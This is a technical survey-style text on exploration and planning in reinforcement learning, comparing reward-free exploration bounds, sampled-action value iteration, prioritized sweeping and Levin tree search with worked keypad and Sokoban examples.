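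Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, split learning into two phases. In the first, the program makes a number of attempts and records where its actions lead, without receiving any reward. In the second, it is given a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from its records, without acting again. The guarantee covers any number of reward functions, including one that rewards only a single state-action pair. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) notes that this is useful because people often design rewards by hand and would otherwise have to repeat the learning for each new version.

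The first phase works as follows:

1. For each state and each step of the attempt, the program invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step.
2. It uses an existing learning method to find policies that collect the invented reward, and changes them to act at random once they arrive.
3. It picks repeatedly from all the policies it has found, runs them and records the results.

Some states are hard to reach whatever the program does, and Jin and colleagues let it ignore them. Let ε be the permitted shortfall in total reward. The program may ignore a state at a given step if every policy reaches it with a probability below $\varepsilon/(2SH^2)$. There are at most SH combinations of state and step, and each could yield at most H in later reward, so ignoring them reduces total reward by at most ε/2.

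For the rest, they prove that the recorded attempts include every state-action pair at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as the best policy for reaching it would. Foster and Rakhlin's lock with 20 steps has 22 states and two actions, so 2SAH is 1,760. Once the program has found its exploration policies, at least one attempt in 1,760 on average takes the rewarded action at the end of the lock, compared with one in 1,048,576 under random play.

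*From Generative to Episodic* (2025) cites a related result for a Q-learning method that explores with every reward set to zero. After K attempts, the method has visited each state at least $K\delta^2/(H^2SA)$ times, where δ is the highest probability of reaching that state under any policy. For the last state of the same lock, δ is 1, so the bound is one visit per 17,600 attempts.

Jin and colleagues' full procedure needs a number of attempts of order

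$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a second term that matters less as ε shrinks. They also prove that no method can do better than order $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. With a known reward, the corresponding figure is $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$, so preparing for every possible reward costs an extra factor of S. None of these formulas depends on how many state-action pairs pay.

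These bounds describe how the number of attempts grows, and they can be very loose for a particular problem. For the 20-step lock and a shortfall of 0.1, the first formula gives about 310 billion attempts, while brute force would need at most 1,048,576. The polynomial bound falls below the brute-force maximum only for much longer locks. The simple learner that needs 21 attempts has a large advantage because it can rely on each action always having the same result.

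### Trees have too many states

A bound that is polynomial in S does not help if S itself grows exponentially. In a tree such as the full-code door, which has 1,111 states, each extra digit multiplies S by about ten. However systematically a program explores such a tree, it will still have to visit most of it. The results of Koenig and Simmons and of Jin and colleagues are therefore consistent with the worst-case bound for unstructured search.

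In *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms*, Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues (2026) show how a learner in a tree can use each attempt to evaluate many policies at once. They study card games and similar games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, where a player who remembers everything never returns to an earlier situation. A policy for such a tree specifies an action in every state, so the keypad has 10^1,111 policies, far too many to test separately. But many policies agree on the route to a given end point, so an attempt with one of them provides data about all the others. Sharing this data gives bounds that sum one term for each end point, of which the keypad has 10,000, rather than one for each policy.

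That is a vast reduction, but only down to the number of complete sequences. The method also assumes that the learner knows the rewards and is uncertain only about the transitions. At the full-code door, knowing the rewards would reveal the code. The result therefore makes learning in trees practical for games, where the rules specify who wins, but the needle problem remains as hard as before.

Treating an ordinary MDP as a tree can also waste effort. At the last-digit door, a program would track 10,000 sequences separately when four states are enough. Shah and colleagues note that in ordinary MDPs the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the number of states.

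### When the program cannot recognise its state

All the savings on chains and graphs require a program to know which state it is in. For example, a keypad might have a lamp that stays green while the code is right so far and turns red after the first wrong key, though the pad still accepts all four digits even after a wrong one. A learner that watches the lamp can open the door within 37 attempts, just as with the lockout door. If the lamp breaks, the same keys still open the door and the mechanism works as before. But the learner can now tell its attempts apart only by the keys it pressed, and even the best learner needs about 5,000 attempts on average.

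In large problems, a program may see every state clearly and still never see the same one twice. A common approach is to describe each state-action pair with a list of d numbers, called features, and to estimate values from those. The hope is that a program can then learn about states it has never visited. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs with Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, examine a case in which this looks easy. The optimal Q values are exactly a weighted sum of the features,

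$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(s,a).$$

The planner knows the features φ and has a simulator. Only the d weights θ are unknown.

The planner could solve for the weights if it had the optimal values of d suitable pairs, since these would give it d equations. But the simulator returns only an immediate reward and a next state. To find a pair's optimal value, the planner already needs a good policy for the steps that follow, and when the only reward is at the end of one sequence, nearly every query returns zero reward.

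Weisz and colleagues prove that any planner that guarantees near-optimal results needs, on some such problem, a number of queries that grows at least as fast as the smaller of $2^H$ and an exponential function of d. The exponential dependence on d arises even though the problem has only d unknowns, because a d-dimensional space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, so a moderate number of weights can distinguish a huge number of possible codes. They also show that a standard method, least-squares value iteration, succeeds with roughly $H^5d^{H+1}/\delta^2$ queries, where δ is the permitted shortfall, and this number is still exponential in the horizon.

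Features do help if they describe the transitions as well as the values. Foster and Rakhlin present efficient algorithms for low-rank MDPs, in which a short list of features determines the probabilities of the next states. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends reward-free exploration to a setting of this kind. Its algorithm gives the learner a bonus for reaching state-action pairs whose features it has seen little of, instead of defining a reward for each state.

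## Planning experiments with a known model: sampled states and actions

Even with a known model, a planner has to find the rewarded action and then propagate the reward's value back to the states that lead to it. Sampling actions affects the computation needed for these two steps differently.

### From full sweeps to sampled actions

Value iteration begins with a guess at the value of every state, usually zero, and improves the guesses in sweeps. For each state it computes the look-ahead value of every action,

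$$L(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. It then replaces V(s) with the highest of these. It keeps two copies of the table, so that all the new values in a sweep come from the old ones.

At the full-code door, the first sweep gives the display 294 a value of 1, because pressing 7 there earns the reward. The second sweep passes that value back to 29, the third to 2, and the fourth to the blank pad. Each sweep computes S × A = 11,110 look-ahead values, so the four sweeps compute 44,440.

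Asynchronous value iteration keeps a single table and updates one state at a time, in any order. Starting with the longest displays, a planner needs only one pass, or 11,110 look-ahead values. If it picks states at random instead, it takes an average of 1,111 updates to pick 294, then another 1,111 for each of 29, 2 and the blank pad. The average total is 44,440 look-ahead values, the same as for full sweeps.

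Both methods check every action each time they update a state, which becomes impractical when A is very large. Tian and colleagues give the example of managing a fleet of vehicles, where the number of actions grows exponentially with the size of the fleet. If each of ten vehicles has ten possible destinations, there are 10 billion joint actions.

Their doubly-asynchronous value iteration (DAVI) samples the actions as well as the states. Each update has four steps:

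1. Pick a state at random.
2. Pick m of its actions at random.
3. Compute the look-ahead values of those m actions and of the best action found so far in that state.
4. Set the state's value to the highest of these m + 1 numbers. If a new action is strictly better than the stored one, store it instead.

The stored action is essential because it lets the method learn the correct value after sampling the rewarded action once. Suppose one of 10,000 actions gives a reward of 1 and m is 10. Without a stored action, only one update in 1,000 would include the rewarded action, and the value would drop back to zero at the next update. A method that averaged its updates would settle at 0.001 instead of 1. Tian and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm of this kind, called sampled-max, which does not converge to the optimal values.

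*Stochastic Q-learning for Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Fourati, Aggarwal and Alouini, 2024) applies a similar idea to learning. Its methods take the maximum over a random set of about log n of the n actions, and one version adds a few recently used actions. For 10,000 actions, the natural logarithm gives a set of about ten. On simulated control tasks, these methods ran faster than the standard ones and sometimes earned more reward. The tasks divide continuous controls into discrete levels, so neighbouring actions probably have similar effects, and a small sample will often include a good one. If only one of 10,000 actions pays, a random set of ten has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it.

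### The convergence proof and its cost

DAVI converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if every state-action pair has a positive probability of being included in an update. Tian and colleagues prove this for finite problems with γ below 1 and rewards between 0 and 1. If all values start at zero, they can only rise, because the stored action prevents a poor sample from lowering them. A second proof extends the result to any starting values.

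To bound the cost, they divide the updates into blocks of N. A block succeeds if it updates every state at least once with a particular optimal action in the sample. Each successful block multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Let q be the smallest probability, over all state-action pairs, that one update includes the pair. The chance that a block misses a given state is at most $(1-q)^N$. There are S states and, say, l blocks, so the chance of any miss is at most $Sl(1-q)^N$. This is no more than δ if

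$$N \ge \frac{\ln(Sl/\delta)}{\ln\left(1/(1-q)\right)} \approx \frac{1}{q}\ln\frac{Sl}{\delta}.$$

Under uniform sampling, an update picks the right state with probability 1/S and includes the right action with probability m/A, so q is m/(SA). Each update computes about m look-ahead values. The cost of one block is therefore

$$m \times \frac{SA}{m}\ln\frac{Sl}{\delta} = SA\ln\frac{Sl}{\delta}.$$

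The sample size m cancels out because a smaller sample reduces the computation per update but proportionally increases the number of updates needed. Asynchronous value iteration needs about S ln(Sl/δ) updates with A look-ahead values each, which is the same total. For 100 states, 1,000 actions, ten blocks and a 5% risk of failure, both methods need about 990,000 look-ahead values per block.

Uniform sampling is also the best choice for this bound. Any other distribution makes some pair less likely than m/(SA) to be sampled, and the bound must hold even if that pair is the one that matters.

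Adding up the next states in one look-ahead value takes up to S operations, which brings the total to order S²A, apart from the logarithm and the number of blocks. Tian and colleagues point out that this nearly matches a lower limit of order S²A from *Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems* (2017). A complete table of transition probabilities has S²A entries. With a simulator in place of the table, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the best possible number of samples as order

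$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

where ε is the permitted error. This also grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs.

These worst-case results can't show when sampling helps. The proof for DAVI relies on each state's sample eventually including one particular optimal action, even if a hundred others are just as good, so it treats every state as if it had only one optimal action.

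Near-optimal actions can increase the number of blocks a planner needs to find an exactly optimal policy. Tian and colleagues show that this number grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action in a state and the next best. With γ = 0.9, reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.001 adds ln(100)/0.1 ≈ 46 blocks to their bound. A planner that only needs a near-optimal policy doesn't need these extra blocks.

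### One state and 10,000 actions

On their single-state problem, where either one or ten of the 10,000 actions give a reward of 1, Tian and colleagues ran DAVI with sample sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They plotted the state's value, averaged over 200 runs, against the amount of computation. Each run used a newly generated problem. With only one state, asynchronous value iteration is the same as ordinary value iteration.

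With one paying action, asynchronous value iteration was the first to reach the full average value of 1. Its average stayed at zero until it had checked all 10,000 actions, then jumped to 1. All four versions of DAVI had made some progress by then because some runs had found the action early, but other runs took much longer. With ten paying actions, all four versions approached the full value before asynchronous value iteration did.

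The average number of look-ahead values needed to find a paying action explains both results. If only one action pays, an update includes it with probability m/A and uses m + 1 look-ahead values, so finding it takes A(m + 1)/m values on average. The table also includes a brute-force scan that records the best action after each check, a method Tian and colleagues did not test.

| Method | One action pays | Ten actions pay |
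|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous value iteration | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Brute-force scan | 5,000 | 909 |
| DAVI, m = 1 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| DAVI, m = 10 | 11,000 | 1,105 |
| DAVI, m = 100 | 10,100 | 1,056 |
| DAVI, m = 1,000 | 10,010 | 1,537 |

DAVI with m = 1 is slow because it uses half its computation to recheck the stored action. With one rewarded action, it should have succeeded in 39% of runs after 10,000 look-ahead values, against about 60% for the larger samples. Averages over 200 runs have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 39% from 60% but too large to distinguish the larger samples from one another. Tian and colleagues also found that m = 1 differed significantly from the other sizes, which performed alike.

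The brute-force scan finds a rewarded action sooner on average than every version of DAVI in both columns. When ten actions were rewarded, DAVI beat asynchronous value iteration because it records a success as soon as it finds one, while asynchronous value iteration checks all 10,000 actions before changing the state's value. This advantage does not come from random sampling, since a scan that updates the value as it goes has it too and never checks an action twice.

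In an appendix, Tian and colleagues gave every action its own reward, drawn from either a Pareto distribution with shape 2.5, which produces a few very large values, or a standard normal distribution. The Pareto results resembled those with one rewarded action, and the normal results resembled those with ten. In the normal case, the results for m = 1 were also much closer to those for the other sample sizes.

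They attribute the result for normally distributed rewards to most rewards being similar and close to zero. The spacing of the highest rewards seems a better explanation, since an action with a reward near zero is still far from the best. In a standard normal distribution, one draw in 10,000 exceeds 3.72 and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09, so an action ranked around tenth out of 10,000 gets about 83% of the top reward. For the Pareto distribution, the corresponding values are 39.8 and 15.8, so the tenth-best action gets only about 40%. Every action gives some reward in both cases, but random sampling gets close to the best reward much sooner when the top rewards are close together.

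### The tree and the random MDP

The other experiments involve many states, so a planner also has to propagate the reward's value back to earlier states. The first uses a tree of depth 2 with 50 actions in each state. Every action leads to one of two new states, which gives 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 states. One randomly chosen action in one of the 10,000 final states gives a reward of 1.

The second is a random MDP with 100 states and 1,000 actions per state. Each action leads with equal probability to one of ten randomly chosen states, and every step has a 10% chance of ending the attempt. One randomly chosen state-action pair gives a reward of 1. Tian and colleagues again ran each method 200 times, with sample sizes of 1 and 10 on the tree and 1, 10 and 100 on the random MDP.

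The paper describes the tree results as similar to those for the single paying action. All the methods differed significantly, and a count of look-ahead values gives their likely order. Ordinary value iteration always needs exactly three sweeps, or 3 × 10,101 × 50 = 1,515,150 look-ahead values. Asynchronous value iteration with random states needs the same number on average, but the number varies widely between runs. DAVI needs (m + 1)/m times as many: 1,666,665 for m = 10 and 3,030,300 for m = 1. When value iteration finishes, about 58% of asynchronous runs should have carried the reward to the root, compared with 51% for DAVI with m = 10 and 19% with m = 1. Value iteration is therefore the first to reach the full average value, although the reward doesn't reach the root until the third sweep.

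On the random MDP, all three versions of DAVI reached the final value sooner than both exhaustive methods, and m = 10 was the fastest. Only one state-action pair still has a reward, but each action can lead to ten of the 100 states, so about 100 of the 1,000 actions in any state can lead to the state containing that pair.

In the appendix, Tian and colleagues also tested both problems with action rewards drawn from a Pareto or normal distribution. On the tree with normal rewards, DAVI with m = 10 converged faster than both exhaustive methods. With Pareto rewards, they report a significant difference between m = 1 and m = 10 but don't say which was faster. On the random MDP, all three versions of DAVI converged faster than both exhaustive methods under either distribution, and m = 100 was the slowest version.

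The convergence proof requires γ below 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, but Tian and colleagues set γ to 1 throughout, and normal and Pareto rewards can fall outside that range. Setting γ to 1 is probably harmless, since attempts on the tree end after three actions, and attempts on the random MDP have a 10% chance of ending at each step, which acts like a discount of 0.9.

### Finding a reward and carrying it back

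Suppose that a planner has just found the reward and must pass its value to one particular earlier state. Asynchronous value iteration picks that state after S updates on average. It computes A look-ahead values in each update, so carrying the reward back one step costs

$$S \times A.$$

With sampled actions, the planner must pick the right state and also sample an action that leads towards the reward. If only one action does so, an update succeeds with probability m/(SA) and costs m + 1 look-ahead values. The average cost is then

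$$SA \times \frac{m+1}{m}.$$

This is always more than SA. But if k actions in that state are equally good and mk is far below A, a sample is about k times as likely to include one of them. The cost falls to roughly

$$\frac{SA}{k} \times \frac{m+1}{m}.$$

In the random MDP, SA is 100,000 and k is about 100. The next table gives the average number of look-ahead values needed, calculated from the exact chance that a sample includes a good action. The last column is the total for finding the reward and carrying it back ten steps, one state at a time.

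| Method | Finding the reward | Carrying it back one step | Total for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous value iteration | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,100,000 |
| DAVI, m = 1 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 220,000 |
| DAVI, m = 10 | 110,000 | 1,680 | 127,000 |
| DAVI, m = 100 | 101,000 | 10,100 | 202,000 |

This simplifies a real run, which passes values to many states at once and repeats the process until they settle. But it reproduces the observed result that all three sample sizes beat asynchronous value iteration, with m = 10 the fastest. DAVI with m = 1 loses time finding the reward. With m = 100, a typical sample includes ten good actions when one would be enough, so each step backwards takes more computation than necessary. The same column explains why m = 100 was the slowest of the three with normal and Pareto rewards, where every action gives some reward and carrying values back therefore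 takes up more of the work.

Sampling does not reduce the computation needed to find a single rewarded pair. If only one of the SA state-action pairs is rewarded, random updates need at least SA look-ahead values on average to find it, whatever m is. The number of good routes affects only the computation needed to carry the value back. If several pairs give equally high rewards, finding one takes less computation, as in the one-state experiment with ten rewarded actions.

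### Prioritized sweeping

Another way to carry values back more cheaply is to choose the states more carefully. After a planner discovers that pressing 7 at 294 pays, the next state worth updating is 29, and a random choice has only a 1 in 1,111 chance of picking it. Moore and Atkeson (1993), in *Prioritized Sweeping*, introduced a method that puts such states first. As van Seijen and Sutton (2013), in *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups*, describe it, the planner keeps a queue of states and repeats these steps:

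1. Take the state with the highest priority from the queue, check all its actions and update its value. Call the change in value Δ.
2. For every state-action pair that can lead to that state, multiply the probability of the transition by the size of Δ.
3. Use the result as the priority of the earlier state. If that state is already in the queue, keep the higher of its two priorities.

On the tree, finding the reward by random updates takes 505,050 look-ahead values on average. When the rewarded state's value rises from 0 to 1, its parent is added to the queue. Updating the parent takes 50 look-ahead values and changes its value, so the root is added to the queue, and updating the root takes another 50. Carrying the value back to the root therefore takes 100 look-ahead values, compared with about 1,010,000 under asynchronous value iteration.

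The total falls only from 1,515,150 to 505,150, because prioritized sweeping has no effect on the search for the reward. If all values start at zero, none changes before the planner finds the reward, so Δ and the priority of every earlier state stay at zero. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which all priorities start at zero and rise only when a later state's value changes. Until a planner finds the reward, it has to choose states by some other rule.

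In general, if a reward lies at the end of an H-step route and only one action leads forward in each state, the computation required is as follows.

| Method | Finding the reward | Carrying it back to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous value iteration | SA | (H − 1)SA |
| DAVI | SA(m + 1)/m | (H − 1)SA(m + 1)/m |
| Prioritized sweeping | SA | (H − 1)A |

Prioritized sweeping can therefore reduce the total by at most a factor of H. For the full-code door, it needs 11,110 + 30 = 11,140 look-ahead values instead of 44,440. The 30 cannot get much smaller, but the 11,110 grows tenfold with each extra digit.

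The table leaves out the work of calculating priorities. In the random MDP, about 10,000 state-action pairs can lead to the rewarded state, and the planner has to calculate a priority for each one. This takes about as much work as a full update of one state, which involves 1,000 actions with ten possible next states each.

Van Seijen and Sutton make the updates themselves cheaper. An ordinary update adds up the values of all possible next states. If only one of those values has changed, their "small backup" subtracts its old contribution and adds the new one:

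$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \gamma\,p(s' \mid s)\left[V(s') - U_s(s')\right],$$

where $U_s(s')$ is the value of s′ that the planner used last time. This version applies to a fixed policy, and p(s′ | s) is the probability of moving to s′ under it. A similar formula works for action values. The cost of a small backup doesn't depend on the number of next states. Tian and colleagues suggest combining this method with DAVI, which samples actions but still adds up every next state. Small backups also leave the search for the reward unchanged in the needle problem, because there is no change in value to pass on.

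Prioritized sweeping also helps learners, which often have time for only a few updates between actions. *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?* (2017) notes that a small, constant number of updates in order of priority can speed up learning considerably. A learner must still reach the reward first. Moore and Atkeson's method also uses past experience to guide exploration, through a mechanism separate from the priority queue.

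### How well the experiments separate the causes

Comparing the tree with the random MDP is less conclusive than comparing the two one-state problems. The tree has 500,000 possible positions for the reward, compared with 100,000 in the random MDP. They also differ in the number of actions per state, the number of next states and whether the planner can return to an earlier state, so the experiment alone doesn't show that the number of routes caused the difference in results.

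The arithmetic suggests that the size of the problem did not decide the outcome. To carry a value back one step, DAVI needs about (m + 1)/(mk) times as many look-ahead values as asynchronous value iteration, and this ratio doesn't depend on S or A. If each state in the random MDP had only one action leading towards the reward, DAVI with m = 10 would need 110,000 look-ahead values per step, compared with 100,000 for asynchronous value iteration, so it would lose its advantage even though the problem was the same size.

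The four-state last-digit door and the lockout door allow a better-controlled comparison. Each has 40 state-action pairs, only one of which gives a reward. Asynchronous value iteration needs 4 × 40 = 160 look-ahead values on average at either door. DAVI with m = 1 needs 80 to find the reward. At the last-digit door, any key leads onward from the first three states, so each step back from the reward takes only eight more, for a total of 104. At the lockout door, only one key leads onward, so each step takes another 80, for a total of 320. These figures ignore the chance that a state's arbitrary starting action is already right. The doors have the same size and rewards, so the transitions alone explain why DAVI needs fewer look-ahead values than asynchronous value iteration at the last-digit door and more at the lockout door.

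In the appendix, DAVI with m = 10 outperformed the exhaustive methods on a tree with the same transitions as the needle version but with normal rewards. Sampling can therefore help on a tree, but it has no advantage when there is a single reward and only one route to it.

None of the experiments tests whether the sampling needs to be random. A planner could shuffle each state's actions once and check the next m on the list at each visit. It would move on as quickly as DAVI but would not repeat an action until it had tried them all. In the random MDP with m = 10, it would find the reward after about 55,550 look-ahead values on average, half as many as DAVI. DAVI may be useful because it leaves a state before checking every action, and randomness may be only a simple way to choose which actions to check.

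A planner with the complete rules could also read the list of rewards directly, without computing any look-ahead values. On the tree, this takes at most 505,050 lookups. The bounds on DAVI's computation allow up to S operations per look-ahead value, or about 5 billion for the same number of pairs. The planner would still need to check nearly every pair, but each check would take much less computation. It could then use prioritized sweeping to carry the value back to earlier states. Reading the list would not help a planner that has only a simulator, because it would have to query the pairs one by one.

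Tian and colleagues suggest that many real-world problems resemble the random MDP more than the needle problem, but they tested only generated problems, so their experiments can't show whether this is true.

### Later work on large action sets

Later methods avoid checking every action by using extra information about the actions or changing the objective. *Think Fast and Far* (2026) studies planning when the program can't observe the state directly. Its planner samples actions from a reference policy, and its convergence rate depends on the number of actions sampled rather than the total number available. In a needle problem, the benefit would depend on how often the reference policy proposes the right action. If the policy proposes it one time in ten, seven draws have a better than even chance of including it. A policy that picks uniformly would give no advantage over random guessing.

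Another possibility is to choose a small set of actions in advance. In *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*, Zhou and Mannor (2025) look for a fixed subset that contains a near-optimal action for every problem in a family of related problems. They prove that their algorithm performs comparably to using the full set, under assumptions about how the problems vary. No small subset works for a family of 10,000 one-state needle problems that each reward a different action, because leaving out any action would make one of the problems unsolvable.

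*Achieving Sample and Computational Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Action Space Reduction* (2023) runs value iteration on groups of actions. Its bound on the loss includes the term

$$2\left(\frac{\beta_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\beta_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right),$$

where β_R and β_P reflect how much the actions in a group differ in their rewards and transitions. Grouping works well if similar actions have similar results. But if a group contains one action that pays 1 and others that pay nothing, β_R could be as high as 1. With γ = 0.9, the first part of the term is then 20, twice the highest possible return, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

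*Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo* (2025) obtains sample bounds that do not depend on the number of states or actions. It can do so because it studies a modified objective that rewards a policy for staying random. The update then involves an average over all actions in place of a maximum, and sampling is good at estimating averages. With a uniform reference distribution, the value of a state in such a problem is

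$$V(s) = \tau\ln\left(\frac{1}{A}\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}\right),$$

where τ controls how strongly the objective favours randomness. For one paying action among 10,000 and τ = 0.1, the value is about 0.12 instead of 1. The modified problem is easier partly because missing the one good action matters less. As τ approaches zero, the value approaches 1, and a planner again has to find that action to estimate it accurately.

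Having many near-optimal actions is not an advantage for every planner. *Blazing the trails before beating the path* (2026) describes an earlier method for known models whose cost grows roughly as

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\gamma)},$$

where κ measures how many near-optimal branches there are at each step. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 4 million for κ = 2, and the exponent is zero for κ = 1. This planner works by ruling out poor branches, so it has less to do when few branches look nearly as good as the best. DAVI benefits from good alternatives because it can store whichever one it finds first. The needle problem is hard for both approaches: only one action is good, but until the planner reaches the reward, it has no evidence for ruling out the others.

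## Tree search: bounds and tests of enumeration against sampling

While every attempt returns zero, rewards can't help a planner choose which action sequence to try first. A policy can, particularly if it comes from solving similar problems. The planner can either try sequences in an order based on their probabilities under the policy or sample them from it. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) proved a bound for each approach in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* and compared the two on a puzzle game.

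The problems studied here have one player, no randomness and a goal that ends the search. The possible action sequences form a tree whose root is the empty sequence, and each node has one child per action. Expanding a node means checking whether it is a goal and, if not, making its children available to the search. The number of nodes expanded measures the work a search takes.

### Listing sequences by probability

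The probability of a node, π(n), is the product of the probabilities of the actions leading to it. A search that always expands the most probable node can run forever without reaching a goal. Suppose that one of two equally likely first actions leads into an endless corridor with a single action at every step. Every node in the corridor has a probability of 1/2, so the search never reaches a goal with a probability of 1/4 in the other branch.

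Levin tree search (LevinTS) avoids this trap by expanding nodes in increasing order of

$$\frac{d(n)}{\pi(n)},$$

where d(n) is the node's depth, the number of steps from the root. Nodes further down the corridor now cost more, so the search eventually turns to the other side. It reaches a goal n* after at most 1 + d(n*)/π(n*) expansions.

Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, give a short proof. Let c be the cost of the goal. Every node that LevinTS expands up to that point costs at most c, so its depth is at most c times its probability. Now take the end points of the expanded tree, meaning the nodes with no expanded children. Every expanded node lies on the path to some end point, and a path to depth d contains d nodes besides the root. The number of expansions is therefore at most

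$$1 + \sum_{\text{end points}} d(n) \;\le\; 1 + c\sum_{\text{end points}} \pi(n) \;\le\; 1 + c,$$

because the probabilities of the end points add up to at most 1. If there are several goals, the bound depends only on the cheapest one.

At the full-code door, a policy that presses each correct key half the time gives the right code a probability of 1/16, so LevinTS needs at most 1 + 4 × 16 = 65 expansions. Under the random policy the bound is 40,001, although the whole tree has only 11,111 nodes, because the proof counts a node once for every path that runs through it. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) mostly removes this double counting by using the sum of 1/π over all nodes on the path as the cost. For the door under the random policy, that gives 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111, exactly the number of nodes in the tree.

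In the worst case, no other search can do much better with the same policy. Orseau and Lelis (2021) prove this in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, using a tree whose root splits into several corridors. Whatever order a program explores them in, one can place the goal just beyond the explored part of the corridor it has searched least relative to that corridor's probability. By then the program has taken about d/π steps.

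### Drawing sequences at random

The sampling method draws actions from the policy, gives up after H steps and starts again from the root. If its hit probability within H steps is p, it makes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost is at most

$$\frac{H}{p}.$$

Here p is the total probability of all goals within H steps. Sampling can therefore be fast when there are many goals, even if each is unlikely, whereas the LevinTS bound depends only on the goal that makes it smallest.

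The method requires a good choice of H. If H is too small, sampling never succeeds, and if it is too large, failed attempts waste steps. Orseau and colleagues' second method, LubyTS, instead varies the length of its attempts according to the sequence

$$1,\,2,\,1,\,4,\,1,\,2,\,1,\,8,\,\dots$$

The nth length is the largest power of two that divides n. Of the first 16 attempts, eight have length 1, four have length 2, two have length 4, and there is one each of lengths 8 and 16. Lengths 1, 2, 4 and 8 thus use eight steps each, and length 16 uses 16. Because the schedule divides its steps almost evenly, not knowing the right length costs only a logarithmic factor. The expected number of steps is at most

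$$H + \frac{H}{p}\left(\log_2\frac{H}{p} + 6.1\right)$$

for whichever H makes this smallest.

### A binary tree of depth 20

The table gives the number of steps each method needs when a binary tree has all its goals at depth 20 and continues below that depth. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 nodes at depth 20. Under the random policy, LevinTS searches the tree level by level.

| Method | One goal | Half the nodes at depth 20 are goals |
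|---|---|---|
| LevinTS | at most 2,097,151 | 1,048,576 to 1,572,864 |
| Sampling with H = 20 | 20,971,520 on average | 40 on average |
| LubyTS | about 445 million on average | about 230 on average |

With one goal, sampling takes ten times as many steps as LevinTS's maximum. LevinTS expands only about two nodes for each sequence of length 20, because the sequences share their early steps, while sampling takes all 20 steps every time, so the ratio is about half the depth. The ratio rises to 13 when sampling is compared with LevinTS's average of 1.57 million steps, because sampling also repeats sequences. LubyTS takes 21 times as long as sampling because it doesn't know the depth.

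When half the nodes at depth 20 are goals, LevinTS must still expand the 1,048,575 nodes above them before it tests any. Sampling needs two attempts on average, or about 40 steps. Its advantage comes from going straight to depth 20 rather than from randomness, since a planner that tried the 20-step sequences in shuffled order, without repeats, would need about as many.

Sampling can be faster even with far fewer goals. With K goals in random positions, sampling takes 20,971,520/K steps on average, while LevinTS always takes more than a million. Sampling is faster on average from K = 20, when only about one sequence in 52,000 reaches a goal. It also uses very little memory because it stores one sequence at a time, while LevinTS stores every node it has expanded.

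### Merging repeated states

These figures assume that every sequence leads to a new state. If the policy depends only on the current state, LevinTS can discard a node whose state it has already reached with at least as high a probability, because it can reach anything below that node through the earlier one with no more search.

Orseau and colleagues give an example in which every left action leads back to the root's state, as in the return-to-start row. Merging nodes with the same state leaves only two per level, so LevinTS needs about 40 expansions to reach a goal at depth 20. Sampling still has to move right 20 times in a row, and the expected number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the depth. A planner also has an advantage over a learner on this row because it can resume from any state instead of walking out from the start after every mistake.

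Merging saves nothing at the full-code door, where no two sequences lead to the same display.

### The Sokoban test

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so a box in a corner can never be moved. Orseau and colleagues used 1,000 computer-generated levels with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. A neural network trained beforehand by reinforcement learning supplied the policy. They also ran LAMA, a general-purpose planner that uses estimates of the distance to the goal.

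| Method | Levels solved | Total expansions |
|---|---|---|
| LevinTS with the random policy | 88 | 94.4 million |
| One sampled sequence per level | 669 | 0.1 million |
| Up to 200 sampled sequences | 881 | 5.8 million |
| LubyTS, up to 512 sequences | 884 | 11.5 million |
| LubyTS, up to 512 sequences, 1% noise | 896 | 10.7 million |
| LevinTS | 1,000 | 6.6 million |
| LevinTS, 1% noise | 1,000 | 5.0 million |
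| LAMA | 1,000 | 3.2 million |

The search with the random policy stopped after 100,000 expansions per level. The other sampling runs solved between 669 and 896 levels. Doubling LubyTS's limit from 256 to 512 sequences raised the number of solved levels only from 870 to 884.

LevinTS used about 3.9 million of its expansions on just two levels. On the other 998 it used about 2.7 million, fewer than LAMA's 3.1 million. The noise mixes the network's policy with 1% of the random policy, so that no action's probability falls below 0.25%. This slightly lengthened the search on easy levels but greatly shortened it on levels where the network gave a necessary move almost no probability.

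LevinTS clearly beat sampling here, but the test does not show how much enumeration itself contributed, because LevinTS also merged repeated states and the sampling methods did not. Merging probably saved a great deal of work, since a Sokoban player who steps left and then right is often back in the same state. Orseau and colleagues did not run LevinTS without merging.

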